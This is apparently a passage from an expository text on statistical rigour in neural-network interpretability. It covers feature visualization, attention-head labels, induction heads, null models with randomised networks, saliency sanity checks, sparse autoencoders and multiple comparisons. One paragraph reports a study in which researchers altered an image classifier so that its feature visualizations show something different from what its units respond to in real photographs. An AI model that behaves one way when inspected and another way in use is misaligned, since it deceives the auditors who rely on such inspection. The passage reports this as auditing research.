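Colin and colleagues later replaced the two-way choice with two other tasks. Some participants clicked where they thought a feature would respond in a new image, and others described the feature in words and rated their confidence. Across six models, confidence was a poor guide to success. Features from DINOv2, a widely used vision model, received the highest average confidence ratings but ranked last in both click accuracy and agreement between descriptions. These results support Leavitt and Morcos's worry about the feeling of understanding, at least for these models.

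### When the picture and the neuron come apart

Feature visualization searches for a maximum, and a function's maximum may reveal little about its values elsewhere. Leavitt and Morcos cite an example from Ferenc Huszár. Suppose a neuron responds more strongly to images that are more probable as samples of random static, in which each pixel varies around mid-grey. The most probable single image has every pixel exactly mid-grey, so the visualization would be a plain grey square, even though the real images that activate the neuron all look like static.

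Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, prove a general version. Suppose a viewer knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, f_max and f_min, and knows both values. Whatever rule the viewer uses to predict the unit's response to other images, some other unit has exactly the same extremes and makes the rule wrong, on at least one image, by

(f_max − f_min) / 2

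or more. Always guessing the midpoint does no worse. The result covers neural networks in general, including trained ones, but it concerns the worst case. Borowski and colleagues' participants beat chance, so real units are often better behaved than this. The picture alone can't tell a viewer which ones are.

Geirhos and colleagues also built a network whose feature visualizations are misleading. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or an image being synthesised for a visualization, and passes on a different signal for each. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization showed a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. They did this to the whole final layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. Making this change requires access to the model, so it matters mainly to an auditor inspecting someone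 else's network.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested visualizations from an unaltered InceptionV1. If the visualization for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units at each layer as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is that between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through about the first two-thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. The test covered only visualizations of final-layer units in one network, so it doesn't undermine the pictures of curve neurons, which are in much earlier layers and are supported by other evidence. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploring a network, but not for confirming claims about it.

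Newer methods produce clearer pictures, but a clearer picture isn't necessarily better evidence about the network. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), rather than maximising activation, adjusts the synthetic image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference photographs. The results have fewer repeated patterns and strange colours, and people found them easier to understand. Görgün and colleagues object to methods that rely on a separate image-generating model, because a viewer can't tell which parts of the picture come from that model. Their own method raises a similar question, since the reference photographs for a dog class show dogs, and some of the structure in the finished picture may come from those photographs.

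## Turning an attention heatmap into a measured claim

An attention heatmap is easier to measure than most interpretability figures, because its cells are already numbers. To test what a heatmap seems to show, a researcher can:

1. write the claim as a prediction about attention weights;
2. choose a statistic that could contradict the prediction;
3. name the population of inputs;
4. choose a comparison;
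5. set the threshold for failure before looking at the result;
6. report the whole distribution as well as the average.

Every step involves choices that can change the conclusion. Such choices help explain a disagreement over one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) labelled head 2.6 (layer 2, head 6, counting from zero) a previous-token head. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) re-tested the head on 150 examples from the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, and questioned the label because the previous token received the highest attention in only 42 per cent of cases.

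### Head 2.6

The label comes from a study of *indirect object identification*. The model reads a sentence that introduces John and Mary and ends with "John gave a drink to", and it should continue with "Mary". In the proposed circuit, head 2.6 copies information about the first "John" to the next token, so that later heads can detect that the name is repeated.

Several predictions would fit this label. The head might attend mainly to the preceding token throughout a text, or only at the token after the first "John", which is all the circuit requires. A researcher also has to decide whether "previous" refers to tokens or to words. Haklay and colleagues list three heads in another model, GPT-2 small, that earlier researchers called "fuzzy" previous-token heads because they attend from the capital letter of one word to the capital letter of the word before. When a word consists of several tokens,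 such a head could fail a strict test while roughly matching its label. The re-test of head 2.6 applied the strict test to text in general.

The choice of statistic matters just as much. Tigges and colleagues define a previous-token score as the average weight on the preceding token, over all tokens and texts. Haklay and colleagues instead counted how often the preceding token received the largest weight. These can disagree widely, as three invented heads show:

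| Weight on the preceding token | Average weight | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.30, with the rest spread thinly over many tokens | 0.30 | 100% |
| Always 0.45, with 0.50 on one other token | 0.45 | 0% |
| 1.00 in 42% of cases; 0.45 in the rest, with 0.55 on one other token | 0.68 | 42% |

The middle head would appear as a clear stripe on a heatmap, even though the preceding token never ranks first. If the preceding token ranks first 42 per cent of the time, its average weight could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.71. The maximum comes from a weight of 1 when the token ranks first and just under 0.5 when it doesn't. To include a head in this circuit, Tigges and colleagues generally required it to score above 10 per cent on the test for its type. Head 2.6 could meet that requirement and still produce Haklay and colleagues' result.

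Heads often put much of their attention on the first token of a text, so the statistic also depends on how the researcher treats that token. Suppose a head always gives 0.60 to the first token and 0.35 to the preceding one, so the preceding token never ranks first. If the researcher leaves out the first token and rescales the other weights to sum to one, the preceding token's weight rises to 0.35/0.40 = 0.875, and it ranks first every time. Haklay and colleagues built this correction into the tool that their agent used to inspect attention, but in describing the 150-example test, they don't specify whether they applied it or which token positions they scored.

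The inputs differed too. Tigges and colleagues studied the circuit on 70 sentences of the John-and-Mary type, whereas the Pile mixes web pages, books, academic papers and computer code. A head could score low on the Pile and still show a consistent pattern on the original sentences, although the agent's experiments, which started from such sentences, did not reliably find one. The population should also specify the version of the model, because heads can change roles during training. In Pythia-160M, Tigges and colleagues found that head 4.6 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion.

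The simplest baseline is a head with no preference among positions. If a token can attend to t positions, including itself, uniform attention gives each a weight of 1/t, and a head that ranked the positions at random would put the preceding token first with probability 1/t. This probability is 50 per cent at the second token, 1 per cent at the hundredth, and about 4 per cent on average across that range. Head 2.6 is far above this, but so is any head that favours nearby tokens. A harder test would compare it with the model's other 143 heads, for which Haklay and colleagues give no figures. If 30 of them also exceeded 42 per cent, the label would not distinguish head 2.6 from those heads. If none came close, head 2.6 would be the best candidate in the model even though it often attends elsewhere, provided the researcher allowed for having picked one head out of 144.

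With 150 independent cases, the 95 per cent interval around the result is roughly

0.42 ± 1.96 √(0.42 × 0.58 / 150) = 0.42 ± 0.08

or 34 to 50 per cent. If some of the cases came from the same passage, they would probably resemble one another, and the interval should be wider. Against a threshold of 4 per cent, the claim easily passes. Against 40 per cent the result is undecided, against 50 per cent it narrowly fails, and against 90 per cent it fails badly. Someone could defend any of these after seeing the result, which is why the threshold has to come first. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds "can be arbitrary" and defend theirs on the grounds that they applied them consistently throughout training. A relative threshold, such as the top 2 per cent of heads, avoids the need to pick a score, but it always selects some heads, even in a model where none shows the pattern.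 Researchers can at least make the commitment a routine part of the work. The circuit-explaining agent built by Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, has to write down its prediction, and what would support or refute it, before it runs a test.

The 42 per cent figure doesn't show what the head does in the other 58 per cent of cases. It might attend slightly more to another nearby token, or it might attend somewhere quite different. If most of the 42 per cent came from tokens in the middle of a word, "joins the pieces of a word" would be a better label than "previous token". A histogram of the weights, broken down by position, kind of token and type of text, would help distinguish these possibilities.

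I expect an unqualified "previous-token head" to rank the previous token first in most cases, but head 2.6 probably doesn't on ordinary text.

 The label therefore narrowed: the measurement supports the weaker claim that this head attends most to the preceding token far more often than chance.

The head may still be reliable at the one position where the circuit depends on it, and its attention in the other 58 per cent of cases may serve some other purpose. Tigges and colleagues' rule also included a causal test, which a head passed only if disabling it reduced the model's preference for the correct name.

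### Induction heads

Researchers defined induction heads by an attention pattern that can be measured. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a text mentions "Marlow Finch" and later reaches "Marlow" again, the head attends to "Finch" and makes it a more likely next token. Elhage and colleagues tested heads of this type on repeated random tokens. When a passage of L tokens appears twice in a row, the head's attention forms a stripe on the heatmap, parallel to the diagonal and L − 1 cells below it.

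In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens, because on ordinary text a head could produce part of that stripe by attending to any earlier word that would plausibly come next. They generated 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common, and repeated the sequence four times after a start-of-text marker. The *prefix-matching score* is the average attention a head gives from each repeated token to the tokens that followed that token's earlier occurrences. They averaged the score over ten such sequences.

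Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use a version that is easier to write down. They take 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, and repeat them once. The score is

S = (1/50) Σᵢ A(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

where r′ᵢ is the second occurrence of rᵢ, and A is the attention weight from that token to the one that followed rᵢ the first time. A perfect head scores 1, and they average over 1,000 sequences.

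Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by both prefix matching and copying, where copying means that the head's output raises the score of the token it attends to. They measured copying separately, on a scale from −1 to 1. Some of their larger models contained heads that matched prefixes well but had negative copying scores. In a heatmap, those heads would show the same stripe as an induction head while making the repeated token less likely.

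Using the score also involves choices about the input and the threshold. Olsson and colleagues note that without the start marker, some heads that match prefixes on real text get abnormally low scores. Scores can also vary with the type of token. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports that in a model that handles both text and speech, prefix-matching heads are distributed similarly for each type of input, but their scores differ in strength. The threshold can greatly change the number of heads that qualify. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3 per cent of heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, and some reach 0.98.

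Olsson and colleagues used the score to support a much larger claim, that induction heads might be responsible for most *in-context learning*. By this they meant a model's improvement at predicting a text as it sees more of it, which they measured by comparing its prediction error (its *loss*) at the 50th and 500th tokens. They offered six kinds of evidence and rated how strongly each supported the claim:

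| Evidence | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together during training | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changing the architecture to make induction heads easier to form shifts both | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong | Medium | No test |
| The same heads can also translate or match abstract patterns | No rating | No rating | Plausibility |
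| Reverse engineering explains how the heads work | Weak | No rating | No rating |
| Measurements look alike in small and large models | No rating | No rating | Analogy |

In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during the same short period of training in which most in-context learning appeared. One-layer models normally developed neither, because an induction head needs information from a head in an earlier layer. Changing the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads improved in-context learning in one-layer models too.

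The evidence was weaker for the large models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. The researchers had only about 15 snapshots of each model's training and did not remove any heads. They acknowledged that some other mechanism might form at the same time and account for much of the improvement. They rated their overall case for large models as medium and correlational.

Later work narrowed the claim. Many researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly, for the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt tested this ability in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, which output a compact representation of the task, such as capitalising a word. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did, which seemed to support the original claim. But heads with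 high induction scores tend to have fairly high function-vector scores too, so the researchers repeated the experiment while keeping the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

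On Olsson and colleagues' own measure, however, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. The earlier result therefore holds up better for predicting long texts than for learning a task from examples.

A high prefix-matching score does not show how much a model relies on the head either. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with up to a billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with short sequences of random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself. This reliably increased induction-head activity but did not consistently improve learning from examples. Removing the strongest induction heads did the most damage, in relative terms, to models trained only on ordinary text. The added sequences closely resembled the ones researchers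 use to compute the score, so training could raise the score without making the heads more important.

### What attention weights leave out

The debate over whether attention explains a model's output predates most of this work on transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied recurrent networks, an older design, on tasks such as classifying reviews. They found that attention weights often agreed only weakly with other measures of which words mattered, and that substituting very different weights could leave the prediction almost unchanged. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each input, without showing that a trained model would produce such weights. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to produce alternative weights,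 those weights were less useful than the originals for guiding a simpler model. They concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on how a researcher defines the term.

In a transformer, researchers can measure some of what attention weights omit, such as the length of the value vectors. Accounting for that length, as Elhage and colleagues did, can reverse a ranking of tokens by weight. A token with a weight of 0.60 and a value vector of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 0.3, while one with a weight of 0.35 and a value vector of length 4 contributes a vector of length 1.4. This could change some of the cases in which head 2.6 attended most to another token.

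Removing a head tests whether the output depends on it, but the result depends on how the head is removed. In their main results, Olsson and colleagues set a head's output to zero while keeping all later attention patterns unchanged. This would miss much of the effect of a previous-token head, which contributes to an induction circuit by influencing where a later head attends. Letting the later patterns change would capture that effect.

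A more specific test replaces the head's attention pattern with the one its label implies. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes such a test in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. In two-layer models without MLPs, Redwood's researchers forced a previous-token head to attend only to the previous token. This recovered 99 per cent of the difference in loss between removing the head and leaving it intact. Replacing an induction head's pattern with a simple version of the induction rule recovered about 65 per cent, and allowing the head to match two tokens in a row added another 10 percentage points.

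The same test would help settle the dispute over head 2.6, especially if researchers ran it on both the John-and-Mary sentences and the Pile. If exact previous-token attention preserved nearly all of the head's effect, its attention to other tokens would matter little to the output, and the original label would describe the head's contribution well. If only half the effect remained, the head would need a different or additional label.

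## Comparing a figure with random networks and with chance

The evidence for head 2.6's label looked strong or weak depending on what it was compared with. Any figure can be compared with a null model, meaning data or a network without the claimed property. If the pattern appears just as often and as clearly in the null model, it is not evidence for that property.

### What a null model keeps and destroys

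A useful null model keeps everything that could produce the pattern for an uninteresting reason, such as the inputs, the method of analysis and the number of places the researcher looked. It removes only the property that the claim is about. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, similarly say that a null model for networks must preserve the architecture and disrupt the computation that the researcher wants to explain.

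A null model that removes too much structure is too weak a test. In a freshly initialised transformer, attention is usually spread almost evenly over the available tokens, so nearly any trained head will look distinctive beside it. A null model can also hide a real effect if it keeps the structure being tested. For example, a second network trained on the same text is a poor control for testing whether the first has learned to represent sentiment, because it has probably learned the same thing.

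Four null models cover most of the figures in this field:

| Null model | What it keeps | What it destroys | What the claim has shown if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised weights | Inputs and architecture | Everything the network learned | The pattern depends on training |
| Shuffled labels | Activations and the size of each category | The link between each input and its label | The pattern is related to the labels |
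| Random directions | The trained network and its activations | Whatever is special about the chosen neuron or feature | This direction differs from an arbitrary one |
| Unrelated concepts | The network, the method and the number of concepts | The relationship between the concepts | The shape reflects that relationship |

A figure can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a projection separates positive film reviews from negative ones. Shuffling the labels would destroy the separation, which would show that the activations carry information about sentiment. But words such as "wonderful" and "dreadful" were already in the input, so a network with random weights might separate the reviews too. The unrelated-concepts test matters most for claims about geometry, because even random concepts can form neat polytopes.

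A researcher can randomise the weights by using the network as it was before training, or by drawing new weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. A researcher can also randomise the layers but keep the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that the model first assigns to tokens. This is often a harder test, because trained embeddings already reflect which words are similar.

### The dead salmon

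Méloux and colleagues take their title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found active regions in the salmon's brain.

The error came from running a very large number of tests. A scan divides the brain into small volumes called voxels, and the analysis tests each one. With 60,000 voxels and a threshold of p < 0.001, about 60 would pass by chance. Bennett, Wolford and Miller report in *The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging* that the salmon's active regions disappeared under any correction for the number of tests. In six major neuroimaging journals, between 25 and 30 per cent of the 2008 articles that used this type of scan had uncorrected thresholds.

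Méloux and colleagues ran a similar demonstration in a neural network, the language model BERT. They gave it random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence. Several principal components correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. A *linear probe*, which predicts a label from a weighted sum of the activations, also did better than chance on sentences not used to train it.

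The comparison with the salmon is only partly fair, because the random network received every word of the reviews, while the fish's brain carried no information about the photographs. Random weights scramble the words but treat them fairly consistently, so the average activation probably still holds traces of which words occurred. Chance could explain some of the correlated components, since 300 sentences yield up to 299 components and about 15 of those would pass a 5 per cent test by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the probe's result, because the researchers tested the probe on held-out sentences. The correlation with sentiment may therefore be real, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had *learned* about sentiment.

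Méloux and colleagues propose a test that addresses this mistake. The researcher chooses a statistic T, such as a probe's accuracy, computes it for the trained network, and repeats the whole analysis on B randomised networks. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

They applied it to a trained BERT with B = 20. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the randomised ones at any layer. The gap between them grew in the later layers. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. They also tested probes for the locations of places in Pythia-160M, this time randomising the layers but keeping the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone held some geographical information, and probes did clearly better on the trained model's final layers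 than on the randomised ones.

The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because comparing it with only 20 randomised networks is a coarse test. If the trained network beats all 20, p is 1/21, or 0.048, and if it loses to just one, p rises to 0.095. If a researcher tested 12 layers and applied the simplest correction, dividing the 0.05 threshold by 12, no layer could pass with fewer than 239 randomised networks.

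Méloux and colleagues call correcting such artefacts "a very low bar". Clearing it shows that training matters to the pattern, but many explanations may still fit the same network, and several circuits can account for one behaviour. They recommend also testing an explanation against meaningful alternatives. For the head in the ferry example, one alternative might be that it links nouns to their modifiers, which a comparison with a random network would not rule out.

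### Saliency maps from randomised networks

Researchers had used randomised weights in this way for years before the salmon comparison, most famously to test the saliency maps of image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several saliency methods on Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits or clothing. They replaced the weights with random numbers one block at a time, starting at the output, until no learned weights remained, and redrew the maps at each stage. If a method's maps hardly change, they can't be showing what the network learned.

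They compared the maps by eye and with several similarity measures. One was the rank correlation between pixel values, which they computed with and without the sign that distinguishes evidence for a class from evidence against it. Another was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images.

| Method | How it makes the map | What happened as the weights became random |
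|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how the output responds to a small change in each pixel | The map changed substantially |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to make a coarser map | The map changed, according to the researchers |
| Guided Backpropagation | Discards negative values while computing the gradient | The map stayed almost the same |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the two previous maps | The map stayed almost the same |
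| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel values | The image's outline stayed visible but the signs were scrambled |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the pixel values | The image's outline stayed visible but the signs were scrambled |

After the researchers had randomised several blocks of Inception v3, a viewer could still make out a bird in the Integrated Gradients map. Rank correlation was consistent with this when they ignored the signs of the attributions, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. GradCAM's result also depends on the measure. Adebayo and colleagues count GradCAM as passing, but on Inception v3 its SSIM scores stayed among the highest, close to those of the two methods that failed.

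Multiplying the gradient by the input explains much of why the bird appears in the map. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient is, and the digit's shape appears in the map even if the gradient is random. The researchers also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model, and found them strikingly similar.

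Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of each digit, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake the Integrated Gradients maps for legitimate ones.

Later papers questioned how much the test proves. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, of the methods it examined, all those that left the gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomised weights. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites work in which Integrated Gradients passed once researchers kept the signs of its attributions, and other work in which it passed or failed depending on the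 task and the model.

Their own objections concern the use of the test to rank methods. One is that noise gets an excellent score. Part of the SSIM of two patches A and B is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a method draws unrelated random noise each time, the covariance is about zero, so the similarity is close to its minimum. The method appears very sensitive to the weights even though its maps contain no information. Gradients in these networks are often noisy, which may have helped them pass.

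The other objection is that a faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised only the upper layers of VGG-16, another image classifier, a lake surface and some grass stayed unimportant because the untouched lower layers barely responded to them. They also compared the methods by blurring the regions each map marked as important and measuring the effect on the classifier's output. On this test, Guided Backpropagation did much better than the gradient methods that had beaten it under randomisation.

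These objections make a ranking by SSIM unreliable, but they don't show that Guided Backpropagation's maps reflect what a network learned. The maps barely changed even when every layer was random, so untouched lower layers can't explain the similarity. The method may do well on the blurring test because it mostly draws edges, and the edges of objects are often important to classifiers. The claim that the map depends on what the network learned failed for Guided Backpropagation. It holds only in part for Integrated Gradients, because the signs depend on the learned weights but much of the visible outline comes from the image.

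### Features from untrained transformers

SAE features usually come with a label and a score as well as a display of top-activating examples. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a good score shows that a feature reflects something the model learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

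- the ordinary trained model;
- the model before any training;
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, matching the average and spread of the trained weights;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept;
- a control with trained weights, in which every token received a fresh random vector each time it appeared.

The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE. The language model Llama 3.1 70B read each feature's top examples and wrote a label. It then saw passages with certain tokens marked and judged from the label whether the feature was active on those tokens. They scored its answers by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct marking above a randomly chosen incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

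For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed close to 0.5. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in small models, where features from randomised networks scored relatively poorly. This fits an earlier result that Heap and colleagues cite, in which such scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

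The control suggests that a random transformer can score well because a given word always enters it as the same vector. The control had all the trained weights but no consistent vector for any word, and its features were unintelligible. When the vectors are consistent, an SAE can find a direction that responds to "harbour" even if the model's layers contain no learned computation, and the label "the word harbour" will predict that feature's activity very accurately.

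Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If p_t is the share of the feature's activity in its top examples that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract features. In the randomised models, entropy tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. However, high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction, because the control had high entropy throughout.

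The claim that these features are interpretable therefore held up, even for random networks, but for the larger models the average interpretability score was not evidence of learned computation. Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models, and they don't argue that SAEs find nothing of value in trained models. Readers can still learn from top-activating examples if they check whether the feature responds to anything beyond one or two words.

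A follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. It mainly used Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The first fixed the decoder's directions at random values. The second did the same to the encoder's weights, so that chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. The third, called "soft-frozen", let the decoder's directions move during training but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

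The restricted SAEs' main scores are close to those of ordinary SAEs. They reached 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding a single feature that identifies a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact about a subject without changing others.

Some of these matches depend on the soft-frozen version, which is much less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to it. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so each feature could move a long way towards something useful. The fully frozen versions did worse on several measures:

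| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. The exception was the test for a single feature that identifies a concept, where an SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.70 at one setting, the same as an ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues think this could be because some of the tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance.

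Training therefore does raise some of these scores, though by less than a reader might assume from an ordinary SAE's score alone. The two papers also test different claims. Heap and colleagues' null model shows what score to expect when the language model has learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues use a fully trained language model, so even random directions can pick up something it learned. Their null model tests whether the SAE found better directions than random ones.

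### A neuron with three meanings

Random directions had already raised doubts about using top-activating examples to interpret BERT. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examines neuron 221 in the model's last layer. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from a collection of novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each set of examples would have supported a confident label, but the three labels are unrelated.

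To find out how typical this was, two annotators judged whether sets of ten sentences had a pattern. Each set contained the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the same space, or random sentences. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the set was random.

| Set of ten sentences | Sets judged | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
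|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns in the top sentences were real, since the two annotators seldom agreed on a pattern in random sentences. But random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is not evidence that a neuron is a special unit in the model. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this largely to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest along almost any direction are likely to be neighbours with something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, which explains why a neuron's pattern changes from one collection to another. Across four collections, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per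 neuron.

The claim that neuron 221 represents questions about songs was narrowed to one collection of text. The experiment doesn't rule out that neurons in BERT have consistent meanings, because a neuron's top ten sentences might fail to reveal its meaning. But it does show that one reader's impression is weak evidence, since the two annotators individually reported a pattern in about a third of the random sets on average.

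### Choosing the best of many

A researcher who displays one head has usually looked at many. GPT-2 Small, a common test model, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in total. Suppose that a head has a 1 per cent chance of passing some test by luck, and that the heads are independent. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99¹⁴⁴ ≈ 0.76

An author who finds such a head and reports "p = 0.01" is therefore reporting a result that would occur about three times in four even if no head had the property. If the author also tries five prompts, and the results are independent across prompts, the probability rises above 99.9 per cent. Dependence between heads in a real model would usually lower these figures, but a reader can't tell by how much without knowing how the author searched.

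Bennett and colleagues describe two ways to allow for this. Controlling the *familywise error rate* limits the chance of even one false positive. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 144 heads would have to reach p < 0.00035. Controlling the *false discovery rate* instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results. In their simulation, an uncorrected test found 80 per cent of the real signal but also produced many false positives. The Bonferroni correction removed the false positives but found only 16 per cent of the signal. Controlling the false discovery rate found 54 per cent, and about 5 per cent of the results were false positives.

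The choice of method depends on the claim. If a paper is about one head, a single false positive would invalidate its main finding, so the stricter method makes sense. In a catalogue of SAE features, some errors are tolerable as long as the reader knows roughly how many to expect. One of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs had 73,728 features, so a test with a 1 per cent error rate would pass about 737 of them by chance.

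Repeating the search on the null model also helps. The researcher might take 99 randomised networks, find the best-scoring head in each, and compare the real model's best head with those 99. Unlike a comparison with an average random head, this accounts for the number of heads and any tendency of heads to resemble one another.

Testing the chosen head on fresh text takes less work, but it only rules out luck that came from the original text. A head that passed because of an accident in a few prompts will probably fail on new ones, but one that passed because its weights happen to favour nearby tokens will keep passing.

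### The lineup

All of these comparisons require a statistic, and sometimes the researcher has only a visual impression that is hard to put into a formula. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, proposed a way to test the impression itself. They call it the *lineup*, after the police procedure in which a witness tries to pick the suspect from a row of innocent people:

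1. Decide what the data would look like without the claimed pattern, and generate 19 datasets of that kind.
2. Plot all 19 in exactly the same way as the real data.
3. Put the real plot at a random position among them.
4. Ask someone who has never seen the real plot to choose the one that looks most different.

If the real data are no different from the rest, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing the real plot, so a correct choice gives p = 0.05. Nobody needs to specify the pattern in advance, because the viewer can respond to anything unusual. An incorrect choice doesn't prove that the pattern is absent, since it may be too faint to see.

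Several viewers make the test stronger. If K viewers choose independently, the probability that k or more of them pick the real plot by luck is

P(X ≥ k) = Σᵢ₌ₖᴷ (K choose i) (1/20)ⁱ (19/20)ᴷ⁻ⁱ

For two or more out of five, this is about 2.3 per cent.

However, viewers of the same 20 plots are not fully independent. The real plot might stand out by accident, perhaps because of one stray point, and most viewers would then choose it for the same reason. If all five always agreed, the chance that they would all pick the real plot by luck would be 5 per cent, while the formula gives about 3 in 10 million. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) therefore uses a distribution similar to the binomial but adjusted for this dependence. Giving each viewer new null plots would reduce the dependence but not remove it, because the real plot, including any stray points, would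 stay the same.

Buja and colleagues also describe the Rorschach protocol, named after the inkblot test, which measures how easily a person sees patterns where there are none. The viewer looks at a series of null plots, without knowing whether the real plot is among them, and reports any structure. Bolukbasi and colleagues' random sentences served much the same purpose.

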